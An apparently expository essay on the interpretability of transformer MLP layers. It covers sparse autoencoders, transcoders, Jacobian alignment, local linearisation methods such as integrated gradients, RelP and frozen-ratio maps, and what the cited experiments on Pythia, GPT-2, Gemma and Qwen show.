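# Sparse input-output maps of transformer MLP layers: transcoders, Jacobian sparsity and local linearisation

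## What an MLP layer computes and why connections through it are hard to read

Sparse input-output maps are simplified substitutes for the MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers of a transformer, the type of neural network behind almost all current language models. They come from mechanistic interpretability, the field that uses a network's weights and internal activity to try to work out how it arrives at its output. An MLP layer is hard to interpret because it passes its input through thousands of nonlinear units at once, and nobody can tell from its weights which concepts in the input produce a given concept in the output. Several methods therefore try to rewrite the layer as a small number of nearly linear connections between units that a person can label. How much to trust such a rewriting depends on how much of the layer's nonlinearity it captures, and on whether it computes its output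 the way the layer does or only produces similar values.

### The layer and its neurons

A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries one vector for each token position from the first layer to the last. Researchers call this vector the residual stream. Each part of the model takes the vector as input and adds its own output to it. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write one block of the model as two additions:

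x_mid = x_pre + the outputs of the attention heads

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

Attention heads move information between token positions, and the MLP layer then works on each position separately. Both add their outputs to the residual stream, so the stream at any depth is the sum of earlier contributions, and we can trace each contribution forward with linear algebra. We can also trace it through attention if we hold fixed how strongly each position attends to the others, but not through the MLP layer, which is nonlinear.

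In its plain form the layer computes

y = W₂ φ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

The matrix W₁ maps the input x into a wider hidden layer, φ acts on each hidden entry separately, and W₂ maps the result back to the width of the residual stream. The simplest choice of φ is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero; GELU is a similar but smooth function. Each hidden unit is called a neuron. Neuron n takes the inner product of x with its row of W₁, adds a bias, applies φ, and multiplies its column of W₂ by the result. The output y is the sum of these scaled columns plus the bias b₂, so each neuron adds a vector along one fixed direction, scaled by an amount that depends nonlinearly on the input.

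Most recent models use a gated form instead:

y = W_down (σ(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x)

Here ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry and σ is a smooth activation function such as GELU. A neuron's activation is now a product, σ(g)·u, where g and u are the inner products of x with two different weight vectors. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, compared the two forms at equal parameter count. The gated form needs a third matrix, so its hidden layer was cut from 3,072 to 2,048 units. On held-out text the ReLU layer reached a log-perplexity of 1.677 and the GELU-gated layer 1.633 (lower is better). Shazeer offered no explanation for the gain. The PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen model families later adopted a close variant called SwiGLU, according to *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026). The gate makes the layer harder to read, because when g and u are both large the neuron is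 close to a product of two linear functions, and doubling the input roughly quadruples the activation.

Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, has a residual stream of 2,560 dimensions and 10,240 neurons in each of its 34 MLP layers. Someone could in principle record what each neuron responds to, but the standard objection is that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they activate on several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition. A network that represents more concepts than it has neurons can spread each concept over several neurons and reuse each neuron for several concepts, which works tolerably well if few of the concepts occur together. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) describes a case in which Gemma 3 4B has to translate the Russian word for "red". Three polysemantic neurons were active in layer 22, and no neuron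 there was devoted to "red".

Researchers still disagree about how bad the problem is. Shabalin and Piotrowski had a language model sort text excerpts by the unit that activated on them. The excerpts that activated a neuron most strongly were about as easy to sort as those for a learned feature. The neurons' scores dropped noticeably only when the excerpts came from the full range of activations. So neurons may be more polysemantic at weak and moderate activations than at their strongest.

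### Features in place of neurons

The common response to polysemantic neurons is to learn a new set of units. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that takes an activation vector x, describes it by a few active features out of a very large number, and rebuilds the vector from that description. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, give the standard form:

f = act(W_enc x + b_enc)

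x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Each feature has an encoder direction (a row of W_enc), which determines when it activates, and a decoder direction (a column of W_dec), which it adds to the reconstruction x̂. The SAEs in their experiments had about 131,000 features. L0 is the average number of features active on a token. Training has to keep L0 low and x̂ close to x, but at a fixed dictionary size, fewer active features generally mean a worse reconstruction, so a reconstruction error is hard to interpret without the corresponding L0.

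Methods differ in how they enforce sparsity. Early SAEs used ReLU as the activation function and penalised the sum of the feature activations (the L1 penalty), because the number of active features gives no useful gradient. But the L1 penalty also shrinks the activations of features that should be on. TopK keeps the k largest values on each token and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no sparsity penalty. JumpReLU gives each feature its own threshold θ, outputs zero below it and leaves values above it unchanged. This removes weak, spurious activations without reducing the genuine ones, whereas a ReLU feature can remove them only by lowering its bias, which reduces both.

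People usually assume that a feature stands for one concept, but this has to be tested. Dunefsky and his co-authors examined 50 random features from an SAE trained on the MLP inputs of Pythia-410M, a small open research model, without knowing whether each one came from the SAE or a competing method. They judged 38 interpretable, 8 possibly interpretable and 4 uninterpretable.

### What two SAEs leave unexplained

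Now place one SAE on the MLP layer's input and another on its output. Both sides have readable features, and one would like to say which input features produce which output features. The chain rule gives the effect of a small change in input feature j on an active output feature i, for the plain form of the layer:

effect of j on i = Σₙ (eᵢ · vₙ) φ′(zₙ) (wₙ · dⱼ)

The sum runs over every neuron n. The factor wₙ · dⱼ measures how strongly the decoder direction of feature j drives neuron n, and eᵢ · vₙ measures how strongly the output of neuron n drives the encoder of feature i. Both factors depend only on the weights. The middle factor, φ′(zₙ), is the slope of the neuron's activation function at its current input zₙ, which depends on every other active feature. A typical SAE feature also combines many neurons, as Dunefsky and colleagues stress, so we cannot expect a few terms to approximate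 the sum. An output feature therefore depends on many input features, through many neurons, by amounts that change with the prompt.

Dunefsky and colleagues illustrate the last difficulty with an input feature for Polish surnames. Suppose an experiment on one prompt establishes that this feature matters for some output feature. The experiment doesn't show whether a feature for English surnames would have the same effect on another prompt, or whether the Polish feature could be active elsewhere while the output feature is inactive. Averaging over many prompts yields a general figure but no longer describes any single prompt. They want an input-invariant connection, a strength between two features that follows from the weights alone. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) states that no such connections exist through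 an ordinary MLP layer, and that one can only approximate the layer linearly under small local changes.

SAEs make the activations on each side of an MLP layer sparse, but ordinary SAE training does nothing to make the connections between them sparse. If 32 features are active on each side for a given token, there are 32 × 32 = 1,024 possible connections on that token. Over two whole dictionaries of 32,000 features there are about a billion. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (Farnik, Lawson et al., 2025) compares this to a Python function with 32,000 arguments, which is impossible to reason about however well the arguments are named, whereas a function with 5 is manageable. The paper's method, the JSAE, penalises connections directly. Transcoders instead replace the layer with a wider, sparsely active network.

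### Slopes, and the example of |x|

The effects in the formula above are slopes, and the general name for a table of slopes is the Jacobian. The Jacobian J(x) of a layer has in row i and column j the partial derivative of output i with respect to input j, at one particular x. For the plain and the gated layer it is

J(x) = W₂ diag(φ′(W₁x + b₁)) W₁

J(x) = W_down [diag(σ′(g) ⊙ u) W_gate + diag(σ(g)) W_up]

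where diag turns a vector into a diagonal matrix, and g and u are now the vectors W_gate x and W_up x. With ReLU, φ′ is either 0 or 1, so the Jacobian is a sum over the neurons that are switched on and stays constant until some neuron switches. In a gated layer the entries drift with almost any change in the input.

The absolute value is the smallest example that has the whole difficulty in it. Two ReLU neurons compute it exactly:

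|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

The function y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) has slope +1 for positive x, where only ReLU(x) is active, and slope −1 for negative x, where only ReLU(−x) is active. The sign of x determines which linear map applies, but no single linear map fits both sides. If x is spread evenly between −1 and 1, the best-fitting straight line is the flat line y = 1/2, which explains none of the variation in y. Averaging the slopes also gives zero, even though y depends only on x. A layer with thousands of ReLU neurons has a kink for each of them, which divides its input space into an enormous number of linear pieces.

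The same example shows that a slope can mispredict the effect of a large change. At x = 0.1 the slope is +1, which implies that lowering x by 1 takes y from 0.1 to −0.9, but the true value is 0.9. A slope of zero can also mislead, because a large enough push may switch on a neuron that is off. Farnik and colleagues acknowledge that a sparse graph of dependencies implies a sparse Jacobian, but the converse need not hold. One therefore has to measure whether slopes predict large changes in a real MLP layer.

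To compare a substitute with the original layer, researchers compare their Jacobians at the same input. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, write out each Jacobian as one long vector, take the cosine similarity of the two vectors, and average over inputs. This is Jacobian alignment:

alignment(A, B) = Σᵢⱼ AᵢⱼBᵢⱼ / (‖A‖ ‖B‖)

where ‖A‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of A. Alignment is 1 when the matrices are positive multiples of each other and 0 when they have nothing in common. A substitute with only k active features and no other path has a Jacobian of rank at most k, so it usually cannot reach 1 at all. For this reason Shabalin and Piotrowski also compute the best value that any matrix of that rank could attain. There is even an argument that a perfect match would be undesirable. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*,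 expects that a feature spread over ten neurons will leave one large component in the Jacobian, plus nine small ones that belong to whatever else those neurons help to represent. A good substitute should ignore the small ones. That is an intuition about superposition, and he offers no measurement for it.

### Reconstruction, replacement and mechanistic faithfulness

Three different tests are in use for substitutes, and it matters a good deal which one a method has passed.

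Reconstruction is how closely the substitute's output ŷ matches the layer's output y. It is usually measured by the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which is the mean squared error divided by the variance of y. An FVU of 0 is a perfect match, and an FVU of 1 is no better than always guessing the average output.

Replacement tests how the whole model's behaviour changes when the substitute runs in place of the layer. One can measure the rise in next-token loss, or the KL divergence between the model's predictions before and after the swap, which is zero when the two probability distributions are identical.

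A substitute for a layer is mechanistically faithful if it reaches its output by the same computation as the layer. Olah draws a comparison with sorting algorithms, which return the same list by quite different steps. He thinks the field was slow to notice that faithfulness had become a question. An SAE only describes, perhaps clumsily, what a vector contains, but a substitute for a layer implies a claim about how the output was computed, and that claim can be false. Lindsey and colleagues measure faithfulness by using Jacobian alignment to test whether the substitute responds to small changes in its input as the layer does.

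A substitute for an MLP layer can do well on replacement and badly on reconstruction. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons of each MLP layer in Gemma 3 4B. The pruned output did poorly on both measures, with an FVU above 1. They then trained a linear map to correct it, which brought the KL divergence below that of the transcoders they compared against, while the FVU stayed substantially higher. Adding further correction terms improved the FVU and left the KL unchanged. This is probably because FVU counts error in every direction according to its size, including directions that make little difference to the later layers. The lower KL is limited evidence of an advantage over transcoders, because the training of the linear map included a KL term, but it does show that a substitute can have a good KL and a poor FVU. The definitions also allow the opposite failure, in which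 a small error falls in a direction to which later layers are very sensitive.

Good reconstruction does not secure faithfulness, as a case from Olah makes plain. Let the layer take the absolute value of each coordinate separately, and let the input p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …) turn up again and again in the training data. The correct output is p itself. A faithful substitute uses three features for this, one per coordinate. A cheaper substitute memorises the point with a single feature,

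p · ReLU(λ p·x − b)

which, with 3λ − b = 1, returns exactly p when the input is p. The error there is zero, the predictions of any model built on top are intact, and L0 has gone down. The slopes give it away. In the real layer each of the three outputs depends only on its own input, so the Jacobian has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. In the memorised version every output depends equally on all three inputs, and the alignment between the two is 1/√3, or about 0.58. Change the first coordinate from 1 to 0 and the layer returns (0, 1, 1), whereas the memorised feature on its own gives three equal numbers. Someone who only ever ran the substitute on its training data would not find out.

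Matching slopes is not enough either. A substitute that adds a nonzero constant vector to the layer's output has the same Jacobian as the layer at every input, so its alignment is a perfect 1 even though every output is wrong. Even a substitute that matches all the outputs and slopes may compute them differently. For example, |x| also equals 2·ReLU(x) − x, which uses one neuron and a linear path instead of two neurons. Alignment is therefore more useful for ruling out unfaithful substitutes than for confirming that a substitute is faithful.

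Olah partly answers this worry. He argues that, for a single ReLU layer, the Jacobian across many inputs is close to a standard form of the weights, because it records which input and output weights go together and which neurons are active at the same time. He also points out that each substitute replaces only one layer and must reproduce the true residual stream after a single nonlinearity, which limits how far its computation can differ from the layer's. But the memorised point meets that constraint on its own input and still gets the mechanism wrong.

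## Local linearisation: reading connections from the layer's own derivative

A trained substitute for an MLP layer may memorise its data, as in the example of the single feature that returns p. Local linearisation avoids that risk by training no substitute. It runs the original layer on a prompt and describes what the layer did there with a linear map. The features on either side still come from trained SAEs, but the map between them comes from the layer's own weights and activations. If the map is the layer's Jacobian, its Jacobian alignment with the layer is 1 by definition. Each map describes the layer on only one input, so a new input requires a new map. Several different linear maps could also reasonably describe the same computation, and they differ on which parts of the input mattered.

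### From weights to connections

Both Jacobians follow from the chain rule. Add a small vector δ to the input x of the plain layer. The neuron inputs z = W₁x + b₁ change by W₁δ, each neuron's activation changes by about φ′(zₙ) times the change in its own input, and W₂ carries the result to the output, which gives W₂ diag(φ′(z)) W₁. In a gated layer, δ moves both factors of the activation σ(gₙ)uₙ, and the product rule gives a term for each:

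change in neuron n ≈ σ′(gₙ) uₙ (W_gate δ)ₙ + σ(gₙ) (W_up δ)ₙ

W_down then carries both terms to the output. As before, write dⱼ for the decoder direction of input feature j and eᵢ for the encoder direction of output feature i. For either form of the layer, the effect of j on i is then

connection from j to i = eᵢᵀ J(x) dⱼ

The connection from feature j to feature i is the rate at which the input to feature i's activation function changes as feature j grows. This rate applies to feature i itself only if feature i is active on that token. Multiplying the connection by feature j's current activation estimates how much feature i's activation would fall without feature j.

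A single backward pass (the procedure that computes gradients during training) from the number eᵢ · y gives the whole row eᵢᵀJ without building the full matrix. The inner products of that row with the decoder directions are the connections from every input feature. Without the JSAE's penalty, there are many of these connections, so the researcher has to pick a threshold and discard the connections below it.

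### Derivative, average slope and frozen ratio

As the example of |x| showed, a slope can mispredict a large change, and removing a feature is usually a large change. A single GELU neuron, for example, has activation zΦ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. At z = 1, the output is 0.841 and the slope is 1.083, so a linear estimate is that setting z to zero lowers the output by 1.083. The output at zero is zero, so the true drop is 0.841 and the estimate is 29% too high.

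Integrated gradients correct this by averaging the slope over the whole change. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, choose a baseline input x′, move in a straight line from it to the actual input x, and accumulate the gradient on the way. For an output F, input j receives

(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xⱼ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

These amounts add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. The average slope of GELU between 0 and 1 is 0.841, so the prediction for our neuron is right. In practice, one estimates this average from a few points along the line. The slopes at 0, 0.1, …, 0.9 average 0.812, which is much closer to 0.841 than 1.083 is.

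A cheaper correction is to freeze the ratio φ(z)/z, that is, to treat the neuron as multiplication by a constant. For GELU the ratio is Φ(z), which is 0.841 at z = 1, so taking the input away removes exactly 0.841. For ReLU the ratio equals the slope and the rule changes nothing. The frozen ratio is exact for a change to zero, and it can be worse than the derivative for other changes. For the same GELU neuron, with the new value of z as the baseline for integrated gradients, the predictions are:

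| Change in z | True change in output | Derivative | Integrated gradients | Frozen ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 0.9 | −0.107 | −0.108 | −0.107 | −0.084 |
| 1 to 0 | −0.841 | −1.083 | −0.841 | −0.841 |
| 1 to −1 | −1.000 | −2.167 | −1.000 | −1.683 |

Integrated gradients attribute the change correctly in this table because only one variable changes. A gated neuron has two factors, so the credit must be divided between them. Suppose both are large, so that the activation is close to g·u, with g = 2 and u = 3. The output is 6. The slope is 3 in g and 2 in u, so multiplying each factor by its slope assigns 6 to each, for a total of 12, twice the output. Integrated gradients from zero assign 3 to each. If we freeze g and let only u vary, all 6 is assigned to u.

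For the gated neuron, setting g alone to zero lowers the output by 6, and so does setting u alone to zero. The derivative gives both effects correctly, but any division of 6 into two shares would get at least one of them wrong. The choice of linearisation therefore depends partly on whether one wants the effect of removing one thing or a set of contributions that adds up to the output.

A more principled objection to frozen ratios is that the attributions depend on how the network is written down. Integrated gradients use only the function's gradients, so they give the same attributions to any two networks that compute the same function. *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) notes that methods whose rules depend on the model's activation functions lack this property. The product is again an example, since g·u equals ((g + u)² − (g − u)²)/4. Freezing the ratio of each square to its input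 assigns 3 to g and 3 to u, whereas freezing g in the original expression assigned nothing to g. The objection has less force in mechanistic interpretability, where the aim is to find out how the network is built. Still, the weights don't determine whether to freeze g or u, so freezing g is a convention.

Integrated gradients also require a choice of baseline. The average slope of the GELU neuron at z = 1 is 0.841 from a baseline of 0 and 0.5 from a baseline of −1. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report that later work found counterexamples to the original claims that integrated gradients are the only method with the desirable properties. They also provide new sets of axioms that only integrated gradients satisfy.

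### Sparse feature circuits

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used these approximations to trace whole circuits, which are small networks of features that account for a behaviour. They trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream in every layer of the six-layer Pythia-70M. They then rewrote each activation as the sum of its SAE features and an error term for what the SAE failed to reconstruct. Because this sum equals the original activation, the model still uses its own MLP layers and its predictions do not change.

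Marks and colleagues' main test case was subject–verb agreement. For the prompts "The teacher" and "The teachers", they measured the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is". A feature's effect is the change in this difference when the model runs on the first prompt with the feature set to its value on the second. This procedure, called activation patching, needs a separate run for each feature. Attribution patching estimates the effects of all features at once, using two forward passes and one backward pass, by multiplying each feature's change in activation by the gradient. When they compared these estimates with the true effects on 30 inputs, attribution patching was generally accurate but underestimated effects in the first MLP layer and the early residual stream. Integrated gradients with ten steps were considerably more accurate there, so they used those to select features.

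For the connections, however, they used the ordinary derivative. The weight of a connection from an upstream feature a to a downstream feature b is

(gradient of the measure with respect to b) × (derivative of b with respect to a) × (change in a)

with both derivatives taken on the original prompt. If a lies in the residual stream and b in the MLP output, the middle factor is eᵢᵀ J dⱼ from above, apart from the normalisation that comes before the layer. For connections between successive points of the residual stream, they subtracted the routes that run through the attention and MLP features in between, so as not to count the same influence twice.

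To test a circuit, they set every feature outside it to its average value and measured how much of the model's preference for the right verb remained, on a scale from 0 (everything set to its average) to 1 (the full model). They tested circuits only from layer 2 onwards, because early features tend to respond to particular words that may not occur in the held-out sentences. Fewer than 100 features and error terms recovered most of the performance, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to recover half. This comparison favours the features, because an error term is an entire vector and can carry much more information than one neuron. Removing the residual-stream error terms severely damaged performance, while removing the MLP and attention error terms did less harm.

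In the circuit for sentences like "The athlete that the managers like", one group of features detects whether the subject is singular or plural, another detects the start of the relative clause, and later features promote the matching verb form. Marks and colleagues cut this circuit to 86 nodes so that there were few enough features to label by hand, and at that size it recovered only 21% of the performance.

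They also used a circuit to repair a classifier meant to distinguish professors from nurses. In its training biographies, gender predicted profession perfectly. On balanced data, the classifier identified profession with 61.9% accuracy and gender with 87.4%. A person then read the features in its circuit and deleted those that seemed irrelevant to the task, which raised accuracy on profession to 88.5% and lowered accuracy on gender to 54.0%. This is good evidence that linear approximations can find features that matter, but much weaker evidence about connections. Both tests keep or delete features and let the model compute everything in between, so they would give the same results even if the weights on the connections through the MLP layers were badly wrong.

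### Frozen ratios against ordinary gradients

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, tried to get something close to the accuracy of integrated gradients for the price of attribution patching. They kept the formula for attribution patching and replaced the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older family of methods that passes a score backwards through a network so that, as far as possible, the total stays the same. For GELU and similar activations the coefficient is the frozen ratio. RelP also freezes the divisor in each normalisation step, and for a gate it counts only half of the gradient of the product, which removes the doubling in the g·u example. Combining the two rules for a gated layer gives the map

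M(x) = ½ W_down [diag((σ(g)/g) ⊙ u) W_gate + diag(σ(g)) W_up]

and, if the layer has no biases, M(x)x is exactly its output.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested this on 100 pairs of prompts about who receives an object. After a sentence in which Mary and John go somewhere and John gives something away, the model should continue with "Mary". They carried out the real activation patching and computed its correlation with each of the two estimates. For patches to MLP outputs the correlations were:

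| Model | MLP layer | Attribution patching | RelP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | plain | 0.195 | 0.992 |
| GPT-2 Medium | plain | 0.551 | 0.993 |
| GPT-2 Large | plain | 0.006 | 0.956 |
| Pythia-70M | plain | 0.507 | 0.967 |
| Pythia-410M | plain | 0.501 | 0.948 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | gated | 0.717 | 0.981 |
| Qwen2-7B | gated | 0.471 | 0.622 |
| Gemma 2 2B | gated | 0.910 | 0.952 |

RelP was nearly perfect for GPT-2 Large, where the ordinary gradient was useless. The gain is much smaller for Qwen2-7B, the largest of the eight models, and a correlation of 0.622 still allows large errors for individual components. Because the sample includes only one larger model, it is hard to tell whether size is the cause.

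An estimate for an MLP output depends on the gradient through everything that comes after it, so the table measures how well each method linearises the later layers together. RelP changes the treatment of both normalisation and activation functions, so the table does not show how much of the gain comes from the frozen ratio. Correlation is insensitive to scale, so a method that got every effect wrong by the same factor would still score 1. The patches used values from another prompt rather than zeros, so the exactness in the GELU example does not carry over, and RelP's good performance here is an empirical finding.

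Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also repeated the agreement experiment on Pythia-70M with the SAEs from *Sparse Feature Circuits*. The circuits found with RelP were about as faithful as those found with ten-step integrated gradients, and somewhat more faithful for circuits made of neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski later used RelP to trace circuits of neurons in Gemma 3.

### A whole model as one linear map

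One can apply the same trick to every nonlinear step of a transformer. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, froze the attention weights, the normalisation divisors and the activated half of each gated MLP at the values that they take on one prompt. For a gated layer this leaves

J⁺(x) = W_down diag(σ(g)) W_up

which is the second half of the true Jacobian. Everything that remains in the model is linear, and many recent models have no biases, so the product of these maps, applied to the embeddings of the prompt's tokens, should return the model's final output vector. It does. The relative error was about 10⁻⁶ in single precision for models from the Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families, and in a revised version, *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, Golden reports an error below 10⁻¹³ in double precision. The ordinary Jacobian, applied to the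 same embeddings, does not reproduce the output.

Golden then decomposed the maps and found that a few directions dominate them. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", the strongest directions in the later layers correspond to words such as "bridge", "highway" and "Golden".

The exact match mostly shows that the freezing was complete and that the remaining operations are linear and have no biases. Under those conditions the match follows from algebra, and a large error would have indicated a mistake in the code. The match doesn't single out J⁺ as the right description, because infinitely many matrices send a given x to a given y. One of them, yxᵀ/‖x‖², would be "exact at this input" for any function. The RelP map M(x) also returns the exact output of a gated layer, but it gives a different account of how the inputs produced it. J⁺ has no term in W_gate, so an input feature that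 acts only by opening gates has a connection of zero in J⁺, although removing it could change the output a great deal. Similarly, for attention, the map shows what passed between positions but not why the model attended to them.

Golden says that the map for a nearby input would be extremely different, and suggests that this matters less for language models because real tokens occupy only isolated points in the embedding space. That seems right for describing a run of the model as it happened, but working out what a feature contributes requires considering activations that did not occur. The best evidence that the maps have some use away from their own input is a small steering experiment. Golden took a map computed on "The Golden Gate" and mixed its output into an intermediate layer while the model continued other prompts. Qwen 3 8B then completed "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden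 Gate Bridge. Golden gives only three such examples, one for each of three models, and labels them pilot results.

### One prompt or a general rule

Ge and colleagues object that linearising an MLP layer gives connections that hold for one input and provide no general rule. This objection applies to all of these methods. In a gated layer, for example, the Jacobian term for W_gate contains uₙ, which can be positive or negative. If an input feature affects neuron n only through a gate that is well open, it increases the neuron's activation on prompts where uₙ is positive and decreases it where uₙ is negative, so the connection changes sign even though the weights stay the same. The derivative from one prompt therefore gives no reason to expect the downstream feature when the upstream feature is active on a new prompt, whereas an input-invariant connection would give such a reason unless other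 features opposed it.

The usual reply is that many questions concern a single prompt. Someone who wants to know why a model gave a particular wrong answer does not need a rule that covers other prompts, and may prefer the layer's own derivative to a general approximation that fits this case badly. Researchers can also compare prompts to find regularities. Marks and colleagues averaged their effects over many sentences of the same form, and the circuit for agreement across a relative clause shared more than 85% of its features with the circuit for agreement across a prepositional phrase. Such regularities are established only for the kinds of sentence tested. But fixed connections do not remove the problem either, because the prompt still determines which features are active. Ge and colleagues concede that their circuits are specific to certain inputs and might not generalise.

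I find the reply convincing for questions about what happened on a prompt, but less convincing for questions about what would have happened without some feature. Removing a feature moves the layer away from the point where we computed the derivative, and the GELU neuron shows that the derivative can then be wrong even on its own prompt. Linearisation is fast enough to rank every feature, and activation patching is fast enough to check the few ranked highest.

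## Transcoders: a wider, sparser substitute for the layer

A transcoder is a separate, wider network trained to predict an MLP layer's output from the layer's input, using only a few of its units on each token. It is less exact than local linearisation but doesn't require a new map for every prompt. Its weights are fixed across prompts, so the strength of the connection from an earlier feature to one of its features is also fixed.

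### Architecture and training

Dunefsky and colleagues define the transcoder with two equations:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

Here x is the input to the MLP layer and z holds the feature activations. As in an SAE, feature i has an encoder vector eᵢ (row i of W_enc) and a decoder vector dᵢ (column i of W_dec). Training minimises

‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared error against the layer's real output. The second is the L1 penalty on the activations. A larger λ gives fewer active features but a larger error.

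These equations are the same as those of a ReLU SAE, but with a different target. They also have the form of a plain MLP layer, so the transcoder differs from the layer it replaces only in having more units and using fewer of them at once. GPT-2 Small has a residual stream of 768 dimensions and 3,072 neurons in each MLP layer. Nearly all of those neurons contribute on every token because GELU is almost never exactly zero. The transcoders that Ge and colleagues trained for this model have 24,576 features per layer, eight times the number of neurons, and on average 20 to 95 of them are active at once, depending on the layer.

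The L1 penalty shrinks activations. In the simplest case, the output needs one feature at activation g, and the feature's decoder vector has length 1. Training then minimises (g − z)² + λz, where z is the learned activation. The minimum is at z = g − λ/2, so the feature comes out too weak by λ/2. Training can also reduce the penalty without changing the output, by making activations smaller and decoder vectors longer. Ge and colleagues prevented this by cutting decoder vectors back to length 1 whenever they grew longer. After training, they discarded features that were rarely or only weakly active. They then retrained the decoder and a scale factor for the activations without the penalty, to undo the shrinkage. These details affect circuit analysis because a connection's strength depends on the length of the decoder vector, so comparing strengths makes little sense if the lengths are arbitrary.

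Researchers had tried the idea earlier. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (January 2024), a set of informal research notes, described sparse networks that predict a model's activations at one point from those at an earlier point, including one that predicts an MLP layer's output from its input. Its features were interpretable, though the team could not yet say whether they were better or worse than an SAE's. The notes for a software release, *Some open-source dictionaries and dictionary learning infrastructure*, report a similar experiment with "MLP stretchers". The results "seemed decent", but the developers dropped the idea. At the end of April 2024, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda published a first account of their circuit method in *Transcoders enable fine-grained interpretable circuit analysis for language models*. Ge and colleagues followed with the same architecture in May.

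### The two factors in a connection

Anthropic's notes already named the reason to prefer a transcoder for circuit work, which is that its input and output weights combine directly with the residual stream. The residual stream is a sum. If transcoders stand in for the MLP layers, each active feature j in an earlier layer contributes the vector zⱼdⱼ to that sum. A feature i in a later transcoder takes the inner product of the sum with its encoder vector, so what reaches its ReLU is

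Σⱼ zⱼ (eᵢ · dⱼ) + (terms from attention heads, embeddings and errors) + bᵢ

The direct contribution of feature j to feature i is therefore zⱼ (eᵢ · dⱼ). The activation zⱼ depends on the prompt, but the dot product eᵢ · dⱼ depends only on the weights, so it is the input-invariant connection Dunefsky and colleagues were looking for.

If an earlier feature's decoder vector has a dot product of 0.4 with a later feature's encoder vector, the earlier feature contributes 1.2 to the later one on a prompt where its activation is 3, 2.0 where its activation is 5, and nothing where it is inactive. The dot product is the same on all three prompts.

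Whether the contribution of 1.2 has any effect depends on the later feature's bias and its other inputs. If its bias is −1.5 and it has no other input, the sum is 1.2 − 1.5 = −0.3 and the ReLU returns zero. If a second feature contributes 0.8, the sum and the activation are both 0.5. Removing the first feature then lowers the sum to −0.7 and the activation to 0, so the activation falls by only 0.5 even though the feature contributed 1.2. A contribution is an exact share of the later feature's input, but finding the effect of removing it still requires applying the ReLU.

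Cancellation of this kind happens in GPT-2 Small. Ge and colleagues studied a feature that is active on text inside square brackets, taken from an SAE trained on the output of the second attention layer. On a string with one pair of brackets nested in another, an opening-bracket feature in the first layer's transcoder supplied 104% of the bracket-text feature's activation just inside the outer pair, 103% inside the inner pair and 314% after the inner pair had closed. These shares exceed 100% because other contributions were negative, mainly that of a closing-bracket feature.

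The bracket contributions come from earlier tokens, so they pass through attention. If a head attends to the earlier token with weight a, and the matrix W_OV describes what the head copies, the contribution is

a zⱼ (eᵢ · W_OV dⱼ)

The prompt fixes a and zⱼ, and the weights fix the rest.

The same algebra applies to a plain MLP layer, where a neuron's contribution to a neuron in a later layer is also its activation times a dot product of fixed weight vectors. Ge and colleagues ask why one nonlinear layer should be an obstacle to circuit analysis when another is acceptable, and answer that sparsity gives the transcoder units that people can interpret. The transcoder also leaves far fewer terms to read, and in models with gated MLPs each of its units has one input vector, while a neuron has two. If transcoder features were no easier to interpret than neurons, much of the reason for replacing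 the MLP layer would disappear.

Fixed connections also include many that never matter. The dot product of two random unit vectors in 768 dimensions typically has a magnitude of about 1/√768, or 0.036. A feature in GPT-2 Small therefore has some nonzero connection to almost all of the 24,576 features of any earlier transcoder, including features that are never active on the same text. The weights give the size of an effect if the earlier feature is active, but real text is needed to find out which features occur together.

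The invariance holds for one step only. Suppose feature j affects feature k in a still later layer by way of the features i of the transcoder in between. The strength of that route is

Σ_{i active} (e_k · dᵢ)(eᵢ · dⱼ)

Every factor in the sum is fixed, but the prompt determines which terms the sum includes. Ge and colleagues therefore claim a linear effect only from one feature to the next. So the Polish-surname feature from the first section may have a fixed connection to a transcoder feature, but its effect on the MLP layer's output can still vary with the prompt.

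### Where the nonlinearity went

The two-neuron formula for |x| is already a transcoder with an L0 of 1, in which the nonlinearity only selects the active feature. The same holds for a transcoder of any size. Call the set of active features A. As long as A stays the same, the transcoder computes

TC(x) = Σ_{i∈A} dᵢ (eᵢᵀx + bᵢ) + b_dec

This is an affine function of x, that is, a linear map plus a constant. All of the nonlinearity is in the selection of A. The Jacobian follows at once:

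J_TC(x) = Σ_{i∈A} dᵢ eᵢᵀ

Each term is an outer product, a rank-1 matrix that maps its input to a multiple of dᵢ determined by the input's component along eᵢ. The rank of the sum is therefore at most the number of active features, which is L0 on average.

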